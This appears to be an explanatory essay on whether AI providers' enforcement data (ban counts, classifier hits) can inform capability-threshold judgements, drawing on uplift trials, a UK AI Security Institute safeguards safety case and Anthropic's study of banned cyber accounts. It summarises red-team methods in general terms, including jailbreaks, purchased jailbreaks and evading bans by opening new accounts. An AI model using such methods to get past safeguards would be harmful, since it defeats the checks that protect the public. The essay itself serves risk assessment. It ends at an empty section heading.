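# Translating trust-and-safety enforcement data into evidence about AI capability thresholds

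## What enforcement teams count and what capability thresholds ask

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, gather two kinds of evidence about misuse. Their enforcement teams, often called trust and safety, look for users who break the rules and produce enforcement data, which consists of records of policy violations, automated filter hits, investigations and banned accounts. Other teams assess severe risk by asking whether a model would give attackers abilities they would otherwise lack, such as making a biological weapon. They compare the answer with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's own safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, filters, access controls and bans.

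Enforcement data might help answer questions about capability thresholds, since enforcement teams see what real people attempt, while risk assessors work mostly with tests. Several developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried to connect the data to thresholds. Others have drawn up severity scales (fixed sets of levels, with criteria, for rating how serious a finding is) that might provide that connection. The first difficulty is what enforcement teams put in each record.

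### From a flagged conversation to a ban

A user might ask Claude, Anthropic's model, a series of questions about a toxin. Anthropic's web page of changes to its safety policy still includes an October 2024 plan for catching such conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The plan concerned the most serious misuse, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic called it non-binding, so a spam case need not go through every step.

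Classifiers, machine-learning models that detect prohibited content, score both the user's text and Claude's reply in real time. The reply classifier updates its score with each token (a word or a piece of one), so the system can intervene before Claude finishes. A classifier hit is a message or conversation that scores high enough to be marked as possibly breaking a rule. The system may block it or let it through.

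A slower check can run afterwards, using more computation without making the user wait. Anthropic's example was a flowchart in which a small model scans the traffic and triggers a stronger one when something looks suspicious. The plan provides for escalation to human reviewers in edge cases and where a decision needs judgement, which suggests that many hits never reach a person. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as a second way for cases to begin, alongside automatic detection, on the services that the act covers.

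The reviewer, or an automated rule, then decides what to do about the account. According to an older copy of its help page, Anthropic warns users whose prompts seem to violate its policy. For customers who use Claude through the programming interface (the API), the warning depends on how much violating behaviour there is across the whole account. That account may belong to a firm with thousands of users, so an "account" is not always a person. The current help page lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service. A banned user can appeal through a form, and the Safeguards team may look at the case again.

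Anthropic's help and transparency pages do not list the fields of its internal records, but each step needs certain entries to work at all. For the toxin conversation they would be roughly these:

- At the hit: the time, the account, the kind of rule the classifier watches, a score, and whether the system blocked the reply.
- At review: the reviewer's decision on whether the user broke a rule, and which one.
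- At the ban: the account, the date, the ground and the action (warning, suspension or termination).
- After an appeal: whether the ban stood.

An investigator can learn far more from the conversation behind a ban than from the ban record, but only while the company keeps the conversation. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

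### What the published totals leave out

Little of this data reaches the public. Anthropic launched its transparency hub with five metrics: banned accounts, appeals, overturned bans, reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation), and government requests for data. The latest figures, in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), show that from January to June 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

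The earlier totals were far smaller. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and the January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half. The count then rose almost eightfold in the next half-year. This could be because more people misused Claude, because the company got better at finding them, or because it started enforcing a different rule more strictly. The share of appeals that succeeded also rose, from about 3 percent to more than 10 percent, which might reflect hastier bans or a different mix of cases.

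The number of bans alone does not show how many accounts break the rules. Let *V* be the number of accounts that break them, *d* the share of those that the provider catches, and *W* the number of accounts it bans by mistake. Then the number of bans is *B* = *dV* + *W*. Anthropic publishes *B*. The number of overturned bans gives a rough estimate of *W*, which is probably too low because most banned users never appeal. Anthropic publishes nothing about *d*, and *V* cannot be calculated without it. A hundred correct bans could mean 200 violators if the provider catches half of them, or 2,000 if it catches one in twenty.

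Anthropic also doesn't break the bans down by reason, severity or model. A breakdown is possible, since Anthropic splits its 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC by how it found the material, although the three parts add up to only 14,825. The single ban total mixes very different things. The hub's 2026 text lists breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions alongside breaches of the Usage Policy.

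That access group may be large. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, a Russian trade-press item, relays a newspaper's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing. According to that reading, users who resold access or connected from unsupported countries brought in 5 to 7 percent of the company's revenue from January to September 2026. The figure is third-hand and measures revenue rather than bans. Still, it makes it plausible that a substantial part of the 11.4 million was unrelated to the model's capabilities.

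The categories also change with company policy. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that from November 2026 Anthropic's usage policy will forbid sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Anthropic expects to enforce this mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, but any bans under the new rule would add to the total even if Claude's capabilities stayed the same.

Counts of banned accounts also don't show how heavily each account was used. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic*, Anthropic found more than 151 million interactions between May and July 2026 in which outsiders used Claude's answers to train rival models. The interactions came from just over 3,500 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 43,000 each. A table of bans would list that campaign as about 3,500 entries, the same as for 3,500 people who had each signed up from an unsupported country.

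### How developers word a capability threshold

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that twelve developers had published policies on severe risk and that nine of those policies include capability thresholds. A threshold is normally based on a threat model, which describes how a certain kind of actor could use a model's help to cause severe harm. Biological weapons are the most useful example because the three largest developers all have a threshold for them.

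Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, sets one threshold at models able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them, where the weapons could do catastrophic damage. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering is its example of a basic background. Anthropic's name for this level is CB-1, as *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on one of its model assessments, records. A higher level, CB-2, concerns well-resourced teams and novel weapons. It asks whether the model could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. (Since its rewrite in early 2026 the policy relies less on fixed thresholds than it used to.)

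OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. According to the wording METR reproduces, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

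Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Without countermeasures, a model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 3.0 of the framework, which METR's survey covers, a model reaches the first level for weapons of mass destruction if it "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so adds to the expected harm at severe scale.

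These definitions depend mainly on two terms, uplift and the counterfactual. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with the model than with the other tools and information available to them. Measuring it means subtracting the counterfactual, which is what the same actor would have achieved without the model. Suppose 25 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with the model's help, and 10 of 100 complete it with a search engine and textbooks. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If 24 of 100 could complete it with the search engine and textbooks, the uplift would be only one percentage point, even though the model is just as capable.

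The choice of baseline matters a great deal, and developers have chosen different ones. OpenAI measures uplift against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests in a footnote a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and its CB-1 wording names no baseline. None of these matches the position of an attacker today, who can switch to a rival's model if one provider bans him. A fixed baseline does prevent a developer from claiming that its model contributes nothing because competitors' models are equally dangerous. But it also means that "uplift" in a safety framework may be measured against a different baseline from "uplift" in an investigator's account of a real case.

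The definitions are loose in other ways too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. This complaint is fair and also applies to Anthropic's "significantly help", so somebody has to decide how much help is enough to meet either threshold.

### How developers test for one

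Evidence about capability thresholds usually comes from benchmarks, expert red teaming, and controlled uplift trials. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, and they are easy to rerun on every new model. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, often with jailbreaks (ways of prompting that get past its safeguards), and judge how good the help is. A controlled uplift trial is the most direct test. The developer gives one group of participants the model and another group only ordinary resources, sets both the same task, and compares the results.

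Developers combine several kinds of tests. According to METR, Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running uplift trials with novices, testing how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and measuring its accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. No single test is enough to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. A benchmark score shows that the model knows the answer, but not what a novice in a laboratory would do with it. An uplift trial compares novices with and without the model, but it uses a harmless stand-in task and volunteers who have no wish to hurt anyone. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

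OpenAI's recent decision about Astra, a model with unusual skill in computer security, shows how a developer makes such a judgement. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded, citing test results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber capabilities. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at that level. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without anyone guiding each step. Astra was unreleased when OpenAI first raised the concern. Developers want to settle threshold questions before release, when the model has no public customers to ban.

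### The two records side by side

To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold like CB-1, an assessor needs at least six facts about the help it gives, and an ordinary ban record contains none of them.

| What the assessor needs | An ordinary ban record | A capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's skill | No entry; a reader may guess it from the full conversation | The developer chooses it, by recruiting novices or experts |
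| The stage of the task | At most a broad rule category, such as "weapons" | The testers set the task, for instance acquiring a pathogen |
| The quality of the answer | No entry; a blocked reply leaves nothing to grade | Experts or an answer key grade it |
| The counterfactual | No entry | An uplift trial has a comparison group; a benchmark has none |
| Whether the actor completed the task | No entry; the provider's view usually ends with the ban | Known for the test task, not for a real weapon |
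| The share of such activity that is detected | No entry; accounts that escaped notice are absent | Does not arise, since the testers see every attempt |
| Rule broken, account, date, action | Yes | No counterpart |

This is not a flaw in the ban record. An enforcement team has to decide quickly and consistently whether an account may stay, and it needs little more than the last row of the table to do that. A user who asks for help with a toxin breaks the same rule whether they are a bored teenager or a trained chemist.

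If a provider bans ten thousand accounts for spam, a threshold assessor learns almost nothing from the bans, and another ten thousand wouldn't help. Everyone already knew that the model could write spam, which requires no scarce expertise and doesn't lead to severe harm.

Suppose a single user returns to the same weapons problem over several weeks. His questions are precise, he notices when an answer is wrong, and he moves from one stage of the work to the next. The ban record would still list only the weapons rule, the account, the date, and the termination. But his conversations with the model may show how skilled he is, where he got stuck, and whether the model helped him continue. That would cover the first three rows of the table for one real person, which spam bans can't do in any number. The assessor would still not know what the user could have found elsewhere, or what he did after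 the ban.

Real cases are less clear, partly because so much biology is dual use, serving both legitimate and harmful ends. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described a user who wanted Claude's help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways related to how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, which was presumably the right outcome for safety but left the assessor with no answer from Claude to grade. To learn what the model could have contributed, someone would have to use the same request in a capability evaluation, testing a version of the model without the block.

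People who investigate misuse draw conclusions about capability from their cases. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that a year earlier the models would not have been as good at a task like optimising the software of a drone or missile, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, reached a less alarming conclusion from OpenAI's cases, which by then included more than 40 disrupted networks. They judged that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining "novel offensive capability". Both are statements about uplift, or close to it, and both rest on experts reading individual cases. A count of bans would not have supported either. Both also describe only the attackers whom the companies noticed, and skilled attackers have more reason and more ability than most to avoid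 notice.

How much that weakens the evidence is debatable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a reason to trust enforcement more than the table suggests, because when a developer serves a model through its own interface and can withdraw it, people will probably notice small-scale misuse before any large-scale misuse happens. That seems right for fraud and much of cybercrime, where attackers fail and try again, and victims complain. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, where there may be few small attacks to warn of a larger one and most of the preparation looks like ordinary laboratory work. Even for fraud and cybercrime, the argument depends on *d*, the share of early misuse that the provider catches, which is missing from both Anthropic's totals and capability tests of the model alone.

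## How safeguard results enter a risk estimate: the UK AI Security Institute's model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk estimate that would account for both what an attacker could do with a model and the safeguards they would meet after release. Capability tests of a bare model leave out those safeguards, and a count of bans doesn't show what the attacker could have done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on the estimate with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and with researchers from MIT and the training programme MATS.

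A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. In the UK AI Security Institute's example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that releasing an AI assistant adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. Capability tests have already shown that the assistant would give attackers real help if it answered every request, so the argument depends on the safeguards.

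In the model, the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. Most cases an enforcement team handles presumably fall well short of this definition.

### How red teamers measure the safeguards

Threat-model experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the route. Red teamers then try to get the assistant to answer them. They can take the requests in any order, word them however they like, and use anything a novice could use, including other AI models and jailbreaks bought on the black market. A grader scores each answer they submit from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from a model without safeguards).

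Red teamers lose time when a submission fails. In the main version, they can submit at most about once every five minutes until an answer scores high enough. A more realistic alternative adds a large time penalty for every wrong submission, since a real novice would lose time by acting on bad advice. Both versions produce a curve for each red teamer, showing how many requests they got answered within a given number of hours.

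The main evaluation doesn't ban any accounts, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Instead, the system flags each time it would have banned a red teamer, and the developer adds time to that red teamer's score. The developer estimates how much time to add by having another red team try to get past the identity checks that stop banned users from opening new accounts. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that this team can't try.

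Suppose a red teamer spends 40 hours getting ten requests answered and would have lost three accounts in the process (these numbers are invented). If the other team needs eight hours to open a new account, the score becomes 64 hours for ten requests. Each ban therefore adds eight hours of an attacker's time to the estimate, which doesn't use the total number of accounts the company has banned since launch.

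In this scheme, when the output classifier identifies a jailbreak by a real user, the developer adds it to the training data for the assistant and the classifiers, and updates them every 24 hours. This should improve the safeguards, but it doesn't measure how good they are.

### From hours to expected harm

The developer then combines the red teamers' curves into one estimate of how long it takes to get any given number of requests past the safeguards. The next step is the "uplift model", which AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes as the link between the safeguards' technical performance and the overall risk estimate.

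In the institute's risk model, safeguards reduce risk by delaying attackers, some of whom will give up. In another invented case, a novice needs 60 answers for his project and can use two a day. Without safeguards, he has them all after 30 days. Getting the answers past the safeguards takes another 50 days, so he needs 80. Suppose 40 percent of novices would keep going for 30 days but only 15 percent for 80, and one in ten of those who get all the answers succeeds. A novice's chance of success at the start is then 4 percent with the unsafeguarded AI model and 1.5 percent with the safeguarded one. If his chance without any AI model is 1 percent, the safeguards cut the uplift from 3 percentage points to half a point.

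Clymer and colleagues use smooth curves where this example has single steps. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the novice puts in time *t*, and let *f*(*t*) describe how novices differ in the time they are willing to put in. With *a* attempts a year and expected damage *D* from each success, the expected annual harm is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates uplift as the difference between *R* in a world with the safeguarded assistant and *R* in a world without the assistant. Safeguards affect uplift by delaying the attacker. If he makes *Q* requests a day and needs extra time *E*(*r*) to get *r* of them past the safeguards, his chance of success at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) is what it would have been at *r*/*Q* without them.

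Since *a* and *D* are the same in both worlds, the calculation has a simple form:

expected extra successes = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

Multiplying by *D* turns the extra successes into extra harm. Most of the inputs come from people's judgement.

| Input | Where the developer gets it |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year (*a*) | Threat-model experts |
| Damage from one success (*D*) | Threat-model experts |
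| Time that novices are willing to spend | Threat-model experts |
| Chance of success without the model | Threat-model experts |
| Chance of success with the bare model | Threat-model experts, using capability tests |
| Requests a novice makes per day (*Q*) | Threat-model experts, using capability tests |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards (*E*) | Red teams, including the team that tests bans |

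Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". One is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, so a more helpful model doesn't lead more people to try. Another is that the model affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

The estimate also has to stay current, because users will find new jailbreaks after release. The red team therefore keeps working, and the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access if the estimate is on track to exceed the limit. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary, but they tested it by simulating the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out their projects. The argument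 is much weaker for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

### What a ban count could add

A ban count can inform at most one of the seven inputs, the number of attempts, and only if the detection rate *d* is known. Anthropic's published totals don't include that rate. The formula has no term for it because experts estimate the number of attempts directly.

In a hypothetical example, users make 1,000 misuse attempts each year. A provider that detects 5 percent of them bans 50 accounts. The next year it installs a better classifier and detects 10 percent, so bans double to 100 even though the amount of misuse hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the bans might conclude that misuse had doubled, but if they also knew both detection rates, they could calculate that there were 1,000 attempts in each year.

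Now suppose that 200 of the attempts are serious, and that the model raises the chance of success from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, as in the earlier example. The expected number of successes rises from two to three. The provider can't measure the half-point increase in the chance of success by counting bans, because it bans the same accounts whether the model's answers were useless or decisive.

An analyst who knows the overall detection rate can still misjudge the harm, because the provider may not catch serious and casual attackers equally often. Suppose it catches 10 percent of the 800 casual attempts and 2 percent of the 200 serious ones, which makes 80 bans and 4 bans. From the overall rate of 8.4 percent, the analyst correctly works out that there were 1,000 attempts. But if he assumes that serious cases make up the same share of the undetected attempts as of the 84 bans, he will estimate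 about 48 serious attempts instead of 200, and his estimate of the harm will be about a quarter of what it should be.

This selection can also work in the other direction. A provider that assigns its best investigators to weapons cases may catch a larger share of the serious users than of the casual ones. Anthropic has reported a rise in high-scoring accounts among the cyber users it banned, which could also partly reflect a change in whom it catches.

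Records of real attacks can still help to describe the world without the AI model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) draws on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI. Although cybersecurity has plenty of recorded attacks, the estimates of uplift rest on benchmarks and judgement. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which experts give separate estimates and then revise them in light of the group's. The researchers also experimented with language models as estimators. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how experts make such estimates. They give a value for each number in the risk model at each of five levels of AI capability, and each level is marked by a benchmark task that the AI model can do.

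### What it takes to measure uplift

Finding the missing half point requires an experiment with people. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that such experiments should become a standard part of safety testing. They recommend adding a third condition, in which the AI works alone on the same tasks, to the usual comparison of people with and without the AI. This shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on what the model wrote.

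Vaccaro and colleagues' main measure, the harmful capability uplift ratio, is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold improvement. When nobody can do the task unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny.

This ratio can't be used directly in a risk estimate. A rise from 1 to 1.5 percent and a rise from 40 to 60 percent both give a ratio of 1.5, but over 200 attempts the first adds one success and the second adds 40. Vaccaro and colleagues also want developers to publish the scores for all three conditions, with confidence intervals, so anyone could calculate the difference.

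They also recommend much larger studies, with enough participants for a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. A study that finds no effect should also test whether any effect is too small to matter, since "no significant difference" may only mean that the study had too few participants. Of the nine entries in their table of public studies, four give no sample size, and the largest of the others had 100 participants, split into groups of 25.

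Even a far better study could not reliably detect small effects. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent with 95 percent reliability requires roughly 13,000 people per group, compared with about 140 for a rise from 1 to 11 percent. A trial of realistic size can therefore detect a large uplift, but it could easily miss one that adds a success for every 200 attempts.

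The harmless stand-in tasks are another difficulty. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly suggest scoring tasks on features such as the expertise and materials they require, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. But nobody can check whether uplift on a stand-in predicts uplift with the real weapon without running the dangerous experiment.

Fraud is easier to test, and enforcement teams see a lot of it. AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 language models, partly to test whether they gathered useful information better than a basic web search. This is a partial counterfactual, because it compares the quality of the information, and a fraudster's chance of success may depend on many other factors.

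### From a trial result to expected deaths

Suppose a trial did find a ten-point rise. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, works out what that might mean for society. He considers only one threat model, in which an individual or a group of up to five people engineers a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

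His model multiplies six numbers:

- how many people have the relevant education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also manage it in the real world, where they would have to obtain materials and avoid detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release starts an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

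Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can make an influenza virus in a trial from 1 to 11 percent, and that expert judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Before any safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to about 1.0 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 percent ranges are very wide. The chance of an epidemic ranges from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the AI and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it, and deaths with the AI range from 1,200 to 305,000.

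The trial would account for only part of that increase. If Righetti raises only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10 percent, expected deaths stay below 10,000. To reach 14,000, he also assumes that AI helps biology PhDs and people without science degrees, and that twice as many non-PhDs try, because people are more willing to attempt something they expect to work. Under his central estimates, removing the assumed doubling lowers the risk by about two-fifths. AISI's model omits this effect because it holds the number of attempts fixed.

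The share of people who would try is one of the weakest numbers in Righetti's model, and the one that enforcement data might conceivably improve. But he puts that share at only roughly 0.3 per million for biology PhDs, 0.03 per million for science graduates and 0.01 per million for everyone else. If those rates also hold for people without the necessary skill, they come to two or three people a year in his worldwide population of about 220 million. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and no one could tell from that total whether one of them belonged to such a person.

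Righetti's work helps more directly with another input to AISI's model, how long a novice is willing to spend. He looked at past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters, and used data on diets and gym memberships as a rough check. He estimates that, of the people who would spend a month on such a project, about 32 percent would last three months and 8 percent a year. On those figures, safeguards that stretched a one-month project to three months would deter about two-thirds of these people.

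### Are the inputs only guesses?

The main objection to both models is that they turn guesses into a precise-looking answer. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The capability tests that inform the guesses are not very solid either. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that AI models quickly reach the top scores on publicly described biology benchmarks, and that it is unclear what those scores imply about real risk. Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs and her co-authors reviewed the research on AI and biological risk and judged existing studies to be "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and transparency.

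Multiplying uncertain numbers also increases the uncertainty. When 11 reviewers gave their own figures for Righetti's model, their typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

Other people can correct a guess once someone has written it down. Righetti kept his model simple so that readers could find the assumptions they disagreed with, and an online version lets them put in their own numbers. His reviewers were six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records. The median expert thought that AI would leave 350,000 people able to make a virus, compared with Righetti's 981,000. The reviewers as a group put the rise in annual risk at 0.1 to 0.6 percent, somewhat below his estimate. Their fairly close result is only weak confirmation, because they had read his draft first.

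This reply seems right, but it works better for some inputs than for others. A good trial could correct the laboratory success rate, but no comparable experiment could show how many people would attempt mass murder, and epidemics caused by lone attackers are too rare to check the final figure against events. Cautious guesses don't fully solve this. Clymer and colleagues warn that a developer who makes every input pessimistic may end up "crying wolf" and restricting a model for no good reason. However, a developer who refuses to write down numbers still has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision depends on the same guesses, which nobody outside the company can then examine.

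## Anthropic's risk score for 832 banned cyber accounts

Cyberattacks are common, unlike man-made epidemics, and some attackers leave a long record with the company whose model they use. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They worked out what each account had used Claude for and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. They concluded that attackers who use AI are becoming more dangerous, and that an attacker's own skill is a poor predictor of how much AI helps them. Both findings would be useful to an assessor if the score measures uplift.

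### From an account to a list of techniques

Anthropic's automated safeguards and threat intelligence team found the accounts. The 832 are only some of the cyber accounts that the company investigated and banned that year. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with records detailed enough to show which techniques the users had tried, but they don't say how many they left out. A user whose first message was blocked would probably not have qualified, so the sample leans towards people who got some way into their work.

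For each account, Anthropic summarised the activity, identified the techniques in the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by the American non-profit MITRE. In the catalogue, a tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving that aim. Phishing, for example, is a technique for getting in. Each technique has an ID number, so two companies that investigate the same attack can compare notes even if they use different names for the same technique.

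The matching produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Accounts averaged about 17 observations each, and the median account used 16 different techniques. Because these numbers are so close, each observation seems to show little more than that an account used a particular technique, regardless of how often. If so, someone who tried a technique on one computer would look much the same as someone who tried it on five hundred.

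Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Two-thirds of all accounts (560) used it to develop malware, 65 percent to disguise malicious code, and 55 percent to get around or disable security software. Far fewer used it after breaking into a network. Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, which means going from the first computer an attacker controls to others on the same network. Lateral movement, gaining higher access rights, removing stolen data and doing the final damage together made up less than 9 percent of the observations.

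### How the score adds up

Guru and colleagues call their score ARiES, for AI Risk Enablement Score. It has three parts:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's intent is, how skilled he is, what threat intelligence suggests about him, and how he tries to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35 points, covers how far the model can enable the harm he asks for and how risky the interface is. The API and Claude Code, a coding tool that can carry out tasks on its own, earn the most interface points.
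- Impact, worth up to 30 points, combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

The total puts the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier. The text of the study doesn't give the cut-offs between tiers or the weights inside each part.

Traditional risk equations in security multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. If one of them is zero, so is the risk, which makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead:

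score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

Anthropic does not multiply the parts of the score because it wants to notice cases in which one part is missing. Two of its examples are cases that defenders would want to know about. In the first, an inexperienced user playing with a coding tool accidentally makes a working exploit that could spread by itself. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because he has no harmful intent, although the model has supplied something dangerous. In the second, someone openly sets out to write malware and succeeds, but nobody has found a victim yet.

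That is a good reason to add the points, but the total can't be used in a risk estimate like the UK AI Security Institute's, which multiplies attempts by the change in the chance of success and by the damage. An account with 80 points isn't twice as likely to succeed as one with 40. Guru and colleagues accept this and describe the scores as measures of "how concerning an AI-involved misuse case is".

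### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months of the study to 56.1 percent in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, but they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The share above a cut-off can also change a lot when the scores change only a little. If the scores in each half-year followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points (an invented figure), a rise of about six points in the average would move the share from 33.5 to 56.1 percent. That rise might come from attackers doing worse things, newer versions of Claude being able to do more, wider use of Claude Code, or classifiers starting to give higher scores. Only the second of these would clearly be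 evidence about the model's capability. Guru and colleagues don't break the rise down into threat, vulnerability and impact, so a reader can't tell what caused it.

Guru and colleagues' better evidence comes from the techniques, which don't depend on the scoring. Between the two half-years, records of account discovery (finding valid user accounts inside a network) rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft by 6.2 percent. Phishing fell by 8.6 percent, and the group of techniques that includes malware development by 12 percent. So the banned users were asking for somewhat more help after a break-in and somewhat less before it. But the shift is modest. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and they say the most common techniques changed little over the year.

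They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but we can't infer it from a selected set of banned accounts.

Next year's figures will be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic is expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques that go with high scores. If that works, the average score could rise even if attackers behave as before. The score also draws on the classifiers, so changing them could change the score that the same behaviour receives.

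### What went with a high score

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues infer that users become much more worrying when they move from preparing with the model to using it inside a live network.

This seems plausible, but the result may be partly circular. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, password theft and a few similar activities "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If the scoring adds points for using these techniques, accounts that used them would score higher by construction. Guru and colleagues guarded against this problem when they looked at skill, but they report no such check for lateral movement.

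Anthropic removed the skill grade from the total score and compared it with the remaining points. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. Removing the grade also left the top six accounts in the same order and barely changed the ranking of the others, but this is weak evidence because removing one of several components usually has little effect on a ranking. Skilled users also didn't try many more techniques. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

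A low correlation could mean that AI has made skill matter less, but it could also partly reflect errors in the skill grades. Claude assigned these grades based on each user's prompts and use of tools. Skill is difficult to judge this way because much of what a user appears to know may have come from the model, and an expert may write short, lazy prompts. Random errors of this kind would pull the correlation towards zero.

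Accounts that used only the chat window, only the API or only coding tools also had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This is odd, because the score gives more points for the API and for coding tools. The interface may be worth only a few points, or chat users may have scored higher on other factors. Eighty percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code, so most of the sample had used an interface that adds more points.

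### GTG-1002 and what the technique list missed

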